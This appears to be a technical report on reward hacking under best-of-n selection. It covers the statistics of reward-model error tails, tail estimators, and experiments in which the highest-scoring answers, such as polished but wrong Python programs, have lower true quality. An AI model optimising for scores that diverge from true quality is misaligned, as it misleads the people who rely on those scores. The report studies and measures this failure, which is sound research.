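| Pass/fail, half correct | 28 | 19 | 7 |
| Normal | 17 | 6 | 31 |

Part of the difference comes from how far each curve can rise by n = 512. For normal rewards and Laplace errors at a correlation of 0.95, the plateau is 4.3 standard deviations above the average reward. The best of 512 normal rewards averages about 3.0, so the curve must still be rising at n = 512. Pass/fail rewards reach their ceiling sooner. For example, when errors are proportional to the reward, every incorrect answer scores 0, so the selected answer is correct as soon as any sampled answer scores above 0.

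### Why 30 degrees of freedom looks safe

Student's t errors with ν = 2.5 and ν = 30 degrees of freedom lead to the same limit, but the approach is slower with ν = 30. The remaining advantage over a random answer contains a factor of n^(−1/ν), which at n = 512 is about 0.08 for ν = 2.5 and 0.81 for ν = 30. Reducing the factor to 0.08 for ν = 30 would take 512^12 samples, or about 3 × 10^32.

The decline also starts at a larger n as ν increases. Gui and colleagues estimate that, when rewards vary little compared with errors, the best n is roughly 1/P(T > √ν), where T follows the t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom. This gives 4, 11 and 26 for ν = 1, 3 and 5, close to the exact pass/fail values above. For ν = 30, it gives about 330,000.

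How soon the limit theory becomes accurate therefore depends heavily on ν. The full formula for the advantage at large n is

(ν + 1)·Γ(1 + 1/ν)·Var(R)/s_n,

where s_n is the level that one error in n exceeds. Gui and colleagues compared it with exact values for ν = 3 and pass/fail rewards with half of the answers correct. The true advantage is 81% of the formula's value at n = 100, 95% at n = 1,000 and 99% at n = 10,000. In terms of accuracy, the chance of selecting a correct answer falls from about 66% at n = 100 to 54% at n = 10,000.

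For ν = 30, uniform rewards and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives an advantage of 5.8 at n = 512, which is impossible because no reward exceeds 1.73. The limit theory does not yet apply at that sample size, and the errors behave almost like normal ones.

### Errors that vary more for bad answers

In twelve further settings, Gui and colleagues tested the prediction that best-of-n converges to the quality level with the widest errors. They kept the uniform rewards and used normal errors with a standard deviation proportional to exp(r/√3) in six settings and to exp(−r/√3) in the other six, where r is the reward. The largest standard deviation is therefore about 7.4 times the smallest.

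When the best answers have the widest errors, the reward of the selected answer is highest at n = 512 for all six correlations. When the worst answers have the widest errors, the reward peaks at n = 4, 6, 12 and 32 for correlations of 0.5 to 0.8, then falls by as much as 1.939. No reward exceeds 1.73, so after the largest drop the selected answer at n = 512 is worse than average, even though every error is normal with mean zero.

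At a correlation of 0.8, the reward model ranks two answers correctly 82.8% of the time. The true reward of the answer it selects still peaks at n = 32, then falls by 0.6 by n = 512. The few bad answers with very large errors rarely appear in a random pair but often do among 512 answers.

The pass/fail version of this problem has only two error widths. Yano and colleagues simulated normal scores with different means and standard deviations for correct and incorrect answers, and with 5%, 10%, 30% or 50% of answers correct. The curves followed all four predicted patterns. Their theory treats the number of correct answers as fixed at np, so they also measured accuracy in just the runs with exactly that number. It was close to the accuracy over all runs, which supports the simplification in the settings they tried.

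Yano and colleagues also report that n*, their estimate of the crossover, matches the best n in the reward-hacking case. This cannot hold in general, because n* was well above the best n in both worked examples in the previous section. The match may look closer on a plot than it is, because accuracy changes slowly near its peak. The simulations are stronger evidence for the predicted shapes than for n* as a stopping point.

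### What a rising curve leaves open

Three groups of settings in the study by Gui and colleagues show no detectable decline by n = 512, but have different limits:

- With normal errors of constant width, the selected reward approaches √3, the best possible value.
- With Student's t errors and 30 degrees of freedom, it returns to 0, the average.
- With normal errors that are widest for the worst answers, and a correlation of 0.9 or 0.95, it falls to −√3, the worst possible value.

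More repetitions at n = 512 would measure these curves more precisely but would not reveal their limits. A larger n would help only if it reached the downturn, which for 30 degrees of freedom may require hundreds of thousands of samples per prompt. Steady improvement in best-of-n tests up to 512 is therefore good evidence for using n = 512, but not for using n = 100,000.

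## Measurements of the upper tail of real reward scores

Researchers know the error distribution in a simulation, but with a real reward model they have only a finite sample of scores, and few of those scores are in the tail. For example, only 100 of 10,000 scores lie above the 99th percentile.

### Quantile plots

A quantile plot is the simplest method. The researcher sorts the scores and plots each one against the value at the same rank in a reference distribution. If the scores follow that distribution, up to a shift and a change of scale, the points lie on a straight line.

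On a normal plot, points that bend upwards at the right-hand end indicate a tail heavier than the normal. That tail may still be light, since exponentially distributed scores also bend upwards. An exponential plot is closer to the definition of a heavy tail, because a heavy tail bends upwards on it with a slope that grows without limit. A tail lighter than the exponential bends downwards.

The few highest scores in a sample are weak evidence about the tail's shape. If the tail is exactly exponential, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores averages one scale parameter, however large the sample is. In about one sample in 20, the gap is at least three times that average.

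### The Hill estimator

The Hill estimator turns the top of the sample into a number. Suppose that the upper tail falls like x^(−α). Among scores above a level u, the chance of exceeding u·e^y is then e^(−αy), so log(X/u) is exponential with mean 1/α. The estimator takes the (k+1)th highest score as u and averages over the k scores above it:

H = (1/k)·[log(x_1/x_(k+1)) + … + log(x_k/x_(k+1))],

where x_1 is the highest score, x_2 the second highest, and so on. H estimates 1/α, with a standard error of about H/√k.

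In an invented example, the six highest of 1,000 scores are 20, 12, 9, 7, 6 and 5. With k = 5, the logarithms of 20/5, 12/5, 9/5, 7/5 and 6/5 are 1.386, 0.875, 0.588, 0.336 and 0.182. Their average is 0.67, so α is about 1.5. The standard error of the average is 0.30, so α is very uncertain.

A small k gives a noisy estimate, but a large k includes scores from the middle of the distribution, where the power law may not hold. In the invented example, H is 0.51 for k = 1 and 0.61 for k = 3. Researchers usually plot H for many values of k and look for a range where it stays level.

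Reward-model scores also have an arbitrary zero point, and moving it changes the estimate. Adding 10 to every invented score lowers H from 0.67 to 0.30 and raises the estimate of α to 3.3. For a true power law, the shift's effect disappears far enough up the tail, but a sample of ordinary size may not reach that far.

H is also never negative, so it can't identify a bounded tail. When the tail is light, H approaches zero slowly. For standard normal scores, it averages about 0.29 over the top 10%, 0.13 over the top 1% and 0.08 over the top 0.1%. A value of 0.2 therefore doesn't establish a power law.

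### The generalized Pareto fit

A more general method uses only the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold u. For the distributions that have an extreme-value limit, these excesses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, in which the probability of an excess above y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

or exp(−y/σ) when ξ = 0. The scale σ depends on the threshold. The shape ξ is positive in the Fréchet case, zero in the Gumbel case and negative in the Weibull case. It equals the limit of a′(x), the derivative of the tail's local length scale, so a Pareto tail has ξ = 1/α and a uniform distribution has ξ = −1. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, because the threshold moves with the scores.

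*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses Richard Smith's 1987 result that the maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√m, where m is the number of scores above the threshold. If ξ is zero, 100 such scores give a standard error of 0.1, and 10,000 give 0.01.

A larger sample does not remove the error caused by setting the threshold too low. Normal scores have ξ = 0 in the limit, but a′(x) is −0.20 at their 95th percentile, −0.13 at the 99th and −0.08 at the 99.9th. A fit to normal data can therefore give a clearly negative estimate of ξ.

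### Two open reward models

Kwa and colleagues made an early measurement of this kind in 2024, using two open reward models that had performed reasonably well on the benchmark RewardBench. These were an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, which Llama 7B-chat generated from five random starting tokens.

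| Reward model | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | random tokens | approximately normal |
| Starling 7B-alpha | random tokens | ambiguous |
| Starling 7B-alpha | written by Llama 7B-chat | approximately normal, with a longer lower tail |

For the text that Llama wrote, the exponential plot bends downwards and the Hill plot never settles, so neither suggests a heavy tail.

In the ambiguous case, the scores have a heavier tail than a normal distribution, the exponential plot has an outlier, and H appears to settle near 0.20 over part of its range. Kwa and colleagues call the Hill plot consistent with a light tail, but by the test they apply to the Llama text, a level stretch would be evidence of a power law with α of about 5. The evidence is weak either way, since normal scores with mean zero produce similar values of H and a single outlier is unremarkable.

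The same reward model gave different tails for different text. The tail depends on the language model and the prompt as well as the reward model. Nobody uses best-of-n to choose among random tokens, so Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama sample. That sample still differs from normal use because its prompts began with five random tokens, which few users' prompts do.

Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for high-scoring sequences, but the scores of those they found were too low, and their probabilities too small, to suggest a heavy tail.

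The Llama sample is large enough to detect a power-law tail with α = 3, but might not be large enough for α = 10. Its top 1% contains 160 scores, so a generalized Pareto fit there would estimate ξ with a standard error of about 0.08 if the true ξ were zero. The two power laws have ξ = 1/α, or about 0.33 and 0.1.

### Correct and incorrect answers

Yano and colleagues scored answers to problems from mathematics and programming benchmarks, using six reward models ranked near the top of RewardBench 2. Their data contain 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model.

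For answers by Pythia-12B to problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, they fitted nine families of distributions to the scores, separately for correct and incorrect answers. They then applied the Anderson–Darling test, which measures how far a sample departs from a fitted distribution and gives extra weight to both ends. The table shows how often six of the families passed for two of the reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B and its 8B counterpart:

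| Family | Upper tail | Limit law | 1.7B, correct | 1.7B, incorrect | 8B, correct | 8B, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | light | Gumbel | 45% | 23% | 41% | 9% |
| Skew-normal | light | Gumbel | 65% | 43% | 56% | 41% |
| Laplace | light | Gumbel | 23% | 0% | 22% | 2% |
| Johnson SU | heavy | Gumbel | 59% | 40% | 54% | 41% |
| Student's t | heavy | Fréchet | 44% | 27% | 42% | 9% |
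| Skew-t | heavy | Fréchet | 56% | 35% | 50% | 34% |

Yano and colleagues conclude that families covered by extreme-value theory describe real scores reasonably well. The fits do not show which kind of tail the scores have, because the skew-normal, Johnson SU and skew-t families pass at similar rates despite differing in tail weight or limit law. Most clearly, families that allow asymmetry do better than the normal, which fits the scores of incorrect answers poorly.

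The published fit statistics also imply that each fit used only about 300 incorrect answers and, on average, fewer than 200 correct ones. A test on so few scores is easy to pass and includes almost no scores above the 99th percentile.

The comparison of means and variances bears more directly on reward hacking. Yano and colleagues report both for all 18 combinations of six reward models and three sets of answers. Correct answers have the higher mean in all 18, and incorrect answers have the larger variance in 16. Both exceptions involve the 4B Skywork model.

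The same pattern appears in 71% of individual problems, where correct answers have a higher mean score but incorrect answers have a larger standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, this pattern predicts reward hacking.

That prediction assumes that a larger variance means a longer upper tail, but in 12 of the 18 combinations the incorrect answers' scores have a longer tail below than above. For answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to the GSM8K problems, the 8B Skywork model's scores for incorrect answers have more than three times the variance of its scores for correct ones. But the upper tail of the incorrect answers' scores is only 0.71 times as long as the lower tail, so much of the extra spread is among low scores, which best-of-n never selects.

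Groups with similar variances can also have different tails. For Pythia-12B's answers to MATH, the same reward model gives the two groups almost equal variances (19 and 20), but the right tail is 1.3 times the left for incorrect answers and 0.88 times for correct ones. Each group's upper quantiles are more useful than its variance for predicting which group supplies the winner.

### Estimates for single prompts

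For best-of-n, the relevant tail is that of the scores for a single prompt. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate this tail separately for 500 prompts, from 1,024 answers per prompt, and use the result to decide how strongly to favour high scores.

Unlike the standard Hill estimator, their method rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and applies the Hill formula to the distance from 1. They model the chance of scoring within u of 1 as u^(1/κ) and estimate κ. This is a Weibull tail with ξ = −κ. A large κ, which they call a heavy tail, means that many answers score close to the maximum, not that scores can be extremely large, so their results can't be compared directly with those of Kwa and colleagues.

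Hsu and colleagues find that κ varies widely between prompts. Some of this variation must be noise, because they estimate κ from only the top √n scores (32 out of 1,024), which gives each estimate a standard error of about 18% of its value. They warn that estimates are noisy with fewer than 50 answers and that a score distribution with several peaks can distort them.

The estimate also depends on the assumed ceiling. If two scores are 0.10 and 0.05 below it, the logarithm of the ratio of these distances is 0.69. Raising the ceiling by 0.10 reduces the logarithm to 0.29.

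### Apparent heavy tails that failed checks

Zhou shows that such estimates can easily mislead. The study applies the same statistics to toxicity scores instead of reward-model scores. Zhou asked whether ξ could distinguish between language models that were equally toxic on average and in their worst tenth of outputs. Four open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, each completed 30,000 prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset once. The Detoxify classifier then gave each completion a probability of being toxic.

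Zhou set the rules before the full runs. A pair of models had to pass five checks:

1. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in mean score lies within a narrow band around zero.
2. The same holds, with a wider band, for the average of the top 10% of scores.
3. At least 500 scores per model exceed the threshold.
4. The generalized Pareto fit passes an Anderson–Darling test.
5. The estimate of ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentile points.

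A pair that passed would count as different in tail shape only if the confidence intervals for ξ did not overlap and the estimates differed by more than 0.10. To detect a difference of 0.10 with 80% probability, a standard test needs at least 1,570 scores above the threshold for each model, or about 31,400 completions if the threshold is the 95th percentile. In Zhou's simulations, the stricter two-part rule reached 80% only for true differences of about 0.15.

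None of the six pairs passed. Three apparent findings disappeared along the way.

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input seemed to raise the shape parameter ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and the goodness-of-fit test did not reject the fit. But only 100 scores lay above the threshold. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 without noise and 0.916 with it.

Zhou's first estimates of ξ, made at the 95th percentile, ranged from 0.91 to 1.21. They indicated a heavy tail in all four models, even though the scores were probabilities, which can't exceed 1. Three of the four fits failed the goodness-of-fit test. Zhou then converted each probability p to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper limit, and refitted above the 99th percentile. All four fits passed, and their estimates of −0.004, −0.055, −0.099 and −0.179 no longer indicated a heavy tail.

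The large positive estimates, which indicate heavy tails, probably come from the scale on which the original scores were measured. Typical toxicity probabilities were around 0.003, and for small p the conversion is close to log p. The original scores therefore behaved like exponentials of the converted ones, and exponentiating an exponential tail produces a power law. Zhou instead attributes the large estimates to the ceiling, which does explain one model's strange estimate of −1.01 at the 99th percentile, where scores had piled up just below 1.

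The third finding appeared after the conversion. Zhou tried five thresholds, and one pair of models had non-overlapping intervals only at the 97th percentile, where their estimates differed by 0.139. The pair failed the stability check because the estimate for one of the models changed by more than 0.05 at neighbouring thresholds.

Zhou interprets the converted tails as exponential, with ξ of about zero. Two of the four confidence intervals lie entirely below zero, but this does not necessarily contradict Zhou's interpretation, because all four include −0.13, the value of a′(x) for a normal distribution at the 99th percentile, and the normal distribution also belongs to the Gumbel case.

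A more serious weakness is that the top 1% of 30,000 scores is only 300, fewer than the 500 the protocol requires. Zhou also chose the 99th percentile after seeing the data, as the paper acknowledges. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the heavy tails than for light ones.

A second kind of score, the average improbability of a completion's tokens under another language model, has no upper limit. It gave no usable estimate because the generalized Pareto fit failed for every model at all three thresholds that Zhou reports. Many of the highest-scoring completions were fragments of code, boilerplate or other unusual text, so the tail was probably a mixture of different kinds of completion.

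For reward models, the ceiling is a concern only if the scores have passed through a sigmoid or a similar function. Kwa and colleagues used raw scores, so the ceiling does not affect their result. Sample size is a wider concern, since getting 500 scores above the 95th percentile for a single prompt requires 10,000 answers to it. Yano and colleagues have just enough answers, but they used far fewer to fit their distributions. A sample of 1,024 answers per prompt is far too small.

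### From the scores to the errors

The theorems on reward hacking concern the errors ε, but these studies measured the scores S. Kwa and colleagues observed only scores, though Zhou describes their finding as one about reward-model errors.

How much we can infer about the errors from a light score tail depends on the true reward R. If R is bounded, as a correctness label is, S and ε on a common scale differ by at most a fixed amount, so they are both heavy-tailed or both light-tailed. If R is unbounded but independent of ε, a light score tail still implies light-tailed errors. Heavy-tailed errors would give S a heavy tail, because an answer with a huge error and at least ordinary quality has a huge score.

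The exception requires an unbounded R that depends on the errors. Suppose S is normal, ε is heavy-tailed and independent of S, and R = S − ε. The largest errors then occur on terrible answers with ordinary scores. Selection by score doesn't favor these errors, so they do less harm than their heavy tail suggests.

Light-tailed errors can also lead to reward hacking if they are widest for bad answers.

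### Pooled prompts

Kwa and colleagues pooled scores from many prompts, as did Zhou. A mixture of light-tailed distributions can look heavy-tailed over the range that a sample covers. Suppose that each prompt's scores are normal with mean zero, and that the standard deviation is 1 for 99% of prompts and 3 for the rest. The fraction of pooled scores above a threshold falls by a factor of 8.6 as the threshold rises from 2 to 3, but by a factor of only 3.1 as it rises from 3 to 4. The decline slows as it would for a heavy tail, even though every prompt's scores are normal. The 1% of prompts with the larger standard deviation produce 97% of the scores above 4.

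Pooling scores across prompts is more likely to make light tails look heavy than to make heavy tails look light. The pooled upper tail is at least as large as any prompt's own upper tail multiplied by that prompt's share of the data, so if the pooled tail is truly light, every prompt in the mixture has a light tail. The light-tailed result for Llama's text is therefore more trustworthy than a heavy-tailed result from the same design would have been. In a finite sample, though, a rare prompt with a heavy tail may contribute too few scores for that tail to be detected.

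### Beyond the largest sampled score

A sample of n answers contains, on average, one score above the 1 − 1/n quantile and gives almost no information about the distribution further up. If one answer in 10,000 has an extremely large error, a pool of 1,024 answers has a 90% chance of containing no such answer, and a pool of 10,000 still has a 37% chance. When none of 10,000 answers shows a defect, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the defect rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

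The limit law can depend on differences in ξ too small to measure. Student's t errors with 30 degrees of freedom have ξ = 1/30, and if rewards are bounded and independent, the selected answer's quality eventually returns to the average as more answers are sampled. Detecting a ξ of 1/30 with 80% probability would take about 7,000 scores above the threshold, or 700,000 answers to one prompt if the threshold is the 99th percentile. Even then, the error from using a finite threshold, about −0.13 for normal scores at that level, would be larger in magnitude than ξ.

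## Experiments that compare scores with true quality

To test whether the highest-scoring answer is a good one, researchers need a true reward for each sampled answer, separate from its score. People are too slow and expensive to judge thousands of answers per prompt, so most experiments use a larger reward model as the judge, or tasks whose answers a program can check.

### A reward model in place of people

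Gao and colleagues took the first approach in 2022. They treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. These smaller models supplied the proxy scores. A version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the answers to a broad range of instructions.

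As n grew, the proxy score of the selected answer kept rising, while its gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score with a simple curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the original model, and shift the scores so that the original model's average is zero. Then

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are positive numbers fitted to each reward model. They chose this form after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 to test it. The curve predicted the new results well, which is better evidence than a good fit to data already in hand.

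The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's location, α/(2β), as its score.) With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or n ≈ 150, and its height is 1. Halving β doubles the height and moves the peak to n ≈ 24 million. The best n is very sensitive to β, just as the crossover n* was to the difference between two standard deviations.

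Larger reward models had a smaller β, and both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the parameter count. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance at any size. Using a larger, 6-billion-parameter model to write the answers made little difference to where the gold score peaked or to the gap between the two scores. Its answers were better to begin with, so selection improved them less.

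These curves are averages over many prompts, and the curves for single prompts are much more erratic. One prompt in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the selected answer is "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it is a sentence about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and at n = 30,000 it is a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Most people would presumably prefer the sponge to the pothole, so the gold scores also contain errors. Gao and colleagues list the difference between their labels and what people want as the study's main limitation.

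### What independent normal errors can explain

The first term of the curve, αd, is what the theory of normal rewards and independent normal errors predicts. In that theory, the selected answer's expected true reward is (σ_R²/σ_S)·m_n, where m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal variables and grows like √(2 log n). Gao and colleagues calculate the KL divergence as log n − (n−1)/n, so d grows like √(log n). The ratio of m_n to d hardly changes over the range they tested:

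| n | d | m_n | m_n/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.54 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.51 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 3.24 | 1.33 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 4.27 | 1.35 |

Under the normal theory, a plot of true reward against d would therefore be nearly a straight line with slope 1.3·σ_R²/σ_S, bending slightly upwards because the ratio is still rising towards √2. The measured gold scores bend down instead, and the term −βd² gives the size of that bend. Because d² is close to log n − 1, this loss grows like log n and eventually exceeds the gain, which grows like √(log n).

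The quadratic term must eventually fail, because the selected answer is never worse than the worst of the n answers, and if gold scores are normal, the expected worst score falls only about as fast as −√(2 log n). With the invented coefficients above, the curve would cross this floor at around d = 10, far beyond any experiment. Gao and colleagues' data support the formula only up to n = 60,000, though they say that the β term leads to an unbounded loss in the limit.

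### Two explanations of the fall

Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to "extremal" Goodhart effects. Selection pushes the winning answers away from the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and its scores stop tracking quality there. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model may learn to reward length itself. Best-of-n would then choose answers that are long without being good. On this account, β falls as reward models get larger because larger models are more robust on unfamiliar text. The paper doesn't test this explanation directly, for example by measuring how unfamiliar the winning answers are.

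Kwa and colleagues, as noted earlier, suspect instead that the errors depend on quality, although heavier-tailed errors could also explain the fall.

Gao and colleagues reported in 2022 that their best-of-n proxy scores curve slightly downwards when plotted against d. Exponential scores would curve upwards, because their maximum grows like log n, and heavy-tailed scores would curve upwards more steeply. The downward curve suggests that the scores are light-tailed, in which case any errors independent of quality would be light-tailed too. Dependence therefore looks like the better explanation, although a rare heavy-tailed error might not show up in such a curve.

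The two accounts are compatible. If the unfamiliar answers are mostly bad and the reward model's errors are largest on them, then the errors depend on quality, in the harmful direction, for the reason Gao and colleagues propose.

### A whole curve from one pool of answers

None of these experiments samples a fresh set of answers for every value of n. The researchers collect one pool of K answers per prompt and calculate what best-of-n would have returned, on average, over all subsets of size n. Sort the pool from the lowest score to the highest, and let r_j be the true reward of the answer at rank j. The answer at rank j wins if the subset contains it and the other n − 1 members all come from the j − 1 answers below it. The estimate is therefore

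V(n) ≈ Σ r_j·C(j−1, n−1)/C(K, n), summed over j from n to K,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Gui and colleagues show that this estimate is unbiased for every n up to K. If several answers tie, each receives the average reward of the tied group.

The four answers from the start of this report can serve as a pool. In order of score, their true rewards are 0.7, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.8:

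| n | Weights, from lowest score to highest | Estimated true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.917 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.850 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.800 |

The highest-scoring answer in the pool has weight n/K, so the right-hand end of the curve depends on very few answers, and at n = K it depends on exactly one per prompt. With 500 prompts and pass/fail rewards, the standard error at n = K can be as large as 2.2 percentage points, regardless of pool size.

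Neighbouring points on the curve also reuse nearly the same answers. In a pool of 32, the estimates for n = 31 and n = 32 both rest almost entirely on the top-scoring answer. If the top-scoring answers happen to be poor, the whole right-hand end of the curve drops, and this noise looks like a smooth decline. To account for this, Gui and colleagues resample whole prompts with their full pools when they calculate intervals, and adjust for having picked the peak after seeing the curve.

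The formula applies only up to n = K, because a subset can't be larger than the pool. Extending a fitted curve beyond K requires an assumption about answers that nobody has sampled.

### Ten thousand answers per problem

Yano and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes with n on the 2,878 problem–model pairs whose scores they had analysed. For each pair and each n, they drew n answers from the pair's pool of 10,000 and repeated the draw 1,000 times.

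The table gives accuracy for four of their six reward models, first over all problems and then over the problems that Yano and colleagues class as showing reward hacking:

| Reward model | All problems, n = 32 | All problems, n = 8,192 | Hacked problems, n = 32 | Hacked problems, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
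| Skywork 8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Allen Institute for AI, 8B | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Over all problems, accuracy rises at every doubling of n from 32 to 8,192 for all four reward models. Yet the normal theory predicts eventual failure for 71% of the problems, given their means and standard deviations. The crossover may lie beyond 8,192 in many of these problems. In others, the extra spread of the incorrect answers may be among low scores, where it does no harm.

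The rise is slow, though. Accuracy rises much faster when a perfect checker chooses from the same answers, and the gap often widens with n.

The decline on the hacked problems is steep, but part of it may come from how the problems were chosen. At n = 8,192, most draws include the highest-scoring answer in the pool of 10,000, so accuracy on a problem depends largely on whether that answer is correct. If Yano and colleagues identified hacked problems from the measured accuracy curves, as seems likely, they selected problems where the top answer is wrong, which partly explains the low accuracy at this n. A cleaner test would use half of each pool to identify the hacked problems and the other half to measure the decline.

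### Failures in code generation

Gui and colleagues used smaller pools but more reward models. Their data come from PPE, a public benchmark for reward models released in 2024, and include 32 answers per prompt and about 500 prompts for each of five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge, following instructions with checkable requirements, and writing short Python programs (MBPP+). Thirteen reward models scored the answers to each task, giving 65 combinations of model and task.

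For each combination, they calculated the "tail excess", the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers out of 32 minus the accuracy of all 32. A negative value means that the top eighth of scores contains more wrong answers than a random sample would. This happened in six combinations, all of them in Python programming:

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Tail excess | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32 |
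|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 53.7% | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 51.4% | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Nemotron 340B | 47.7% | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46.4% | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45.2% | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Starling 7B | 38.7% | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |

The table is consistent with the rule that a second sample helps only if ranking accuracy exceeds 50%. The two reward models above 50% give the best results at n = 2, and the four below 50% make results worse from the second sample onwards.

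Eurus is the only one of the 65 combinations in which accuracy clearly rises and then falls. Accuracy peaks at n = 2 and is 0.059 lower by n = 32 (95% interval 0.018 to 0.100). However, the tail excess for Eurus is sensitive to the cutoff, changing from negative when the tail includes the top four answers to +0.003 when it includes the top eight.

A reward model can have light-tailed scores and still rank wrong answers above right ones. The scores of the reward model Starling 7B-alpha looked light-tailed when Kwa and colleagues measured them on text written by Llama, but on Python programs it gives wrong answers higher scores than right ones.

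The wrong programs with the highest scores are about 13% longer than other wrong programs, slightly more likely to be valid Python, and more often accompanied by an explanation outside the code. They are 13 percentage points less likely to contain examples or tests. This suggests that polish raises the reward models' scores, but nobody edited the programs to see whether the scores would change.

The failure also depends on which language model wrote the answers. The tail excess of Eurus is +0.130 for programs by Llama 3 8B and −0.127 for programs by Claude 3 Haiku. For the other five failing reward models, the tail excess also changes sign between language models. An n that is safe for one language model may therefore be unsafe for another, even with the same task and reward model. The benchmark dates from 2024, so its reward models and language models are older than those in current use.

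### A failure under one input format

To test larger values of n, Gui and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems and 1,319 grade-school problems. Four reward models scored each answer twice, once with the question and once without it. Accuracy clearly fell in only one of the 16 resulting conditions, when the Tulu 3 reward model scored answers to the competition problems without the questions.

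It would be natural to blame the missing question, but two further tests count against this. In one, the researchers replaced the question with the words "[Question omitted]". In the other, they paired each answer with the wrong question:

| Input to the Tulu 3 reward model | Ranking accuracy | Best n | Fall by n = 256 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | 64 | 0.005 | −0.012 to 0.022 |
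| Answer alone | 58.1% | 4 | 0.060 | 0.032 to 0.088 |
| Question omitted | 69.8% | 96 | 0.008 | −0.007 to 0.023 |
| Wrong question | 61.3% | 16 | 0.010 | −0.014 to 0.034 |

Accuracy doesn't clearly fall when the question is omitted, even though the reward model has no more information about the problem than in the answer-only condition. The two conditions differ in format. The answer-only condition put the answer in place of the user's message, but the reward model was designed to score replies to a user. For the same answers with the same true rewards, the upper tail of the scores can therefore be sound or defective depending on how the input is arranged.

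Length doesn't explain this failure. The top 1% of answers in the failing condition are slightly shorter than the rest and less likely to mark a final answer.

### Language models as judges

In work first released in December 2025, Halder and Pehlevan tested a language model as the judge of answers to grade-school mathematics questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B wrote the answers, and either Mistral-7B-Instruct or a specialised mathematics reward model scored them. Halder and Pehlevan then selected one of k answers, each with probability proportional to exp(score/T). Lowering the temperature T favours high scores more strongly, and the limit as T goes to zero is best-of-k. They observed a finite best k, and a best temperature for a given k.

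Their theoretical model shows how a finite best k can arise. When T is high, the first effect of selection is to reduce the expected squared error by A·(1 − 1/k). A is positive unless the judge's preferred answer and the correct one lie far enough apart on opposite sides of the model's average answer. The second effect raises the error by B·(1 − 1/k)(1 − 2/k). This term is zero at k = 2, so going from one answer to two only reduces the error. After that, both terms grow, and the second can grow faster. If B is half of A and later terms are negligible, the best k is 4. B increases with the squared distance between the model's average answer and the judge's preferred one, so a finite best k is more likely when those two answers are far apart.

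The experimental peak is weaker evidence for a finite best k than the theory is. Gui and colleagues also tested four reward models on grade-school mathematics. All four had an apparent best n between 12 and 24, but none showed a later fall distinguishable from zero. The finite best k on these questions may therefore be random variation around a plateau.

### Ranking accuracy against the tail

If the problem is in the upper tail, a measurement of the tail should predict it better than ranking accuracy does. Gui and colleagues tested this by splitting the prompts for each of the 65 combinations into two halves and using each half to predict the results on the other, which gave 130 cases. In nine of them, limiting n clearly improved accuracy on the half that wasn't used to choose the limit.

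They judged each predictor by the chance that it rates a random case of this kind as riskier than a random other case. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Needs correctness labels | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | yes | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Ranking accuracy | yes | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
| Spread of the highest scores | no | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the failures about as well as the tail measure. The difference was 0.012, with an interval that includes zero. With only nine positive cases, the study couldn't have detected a modest advantage for either measure.

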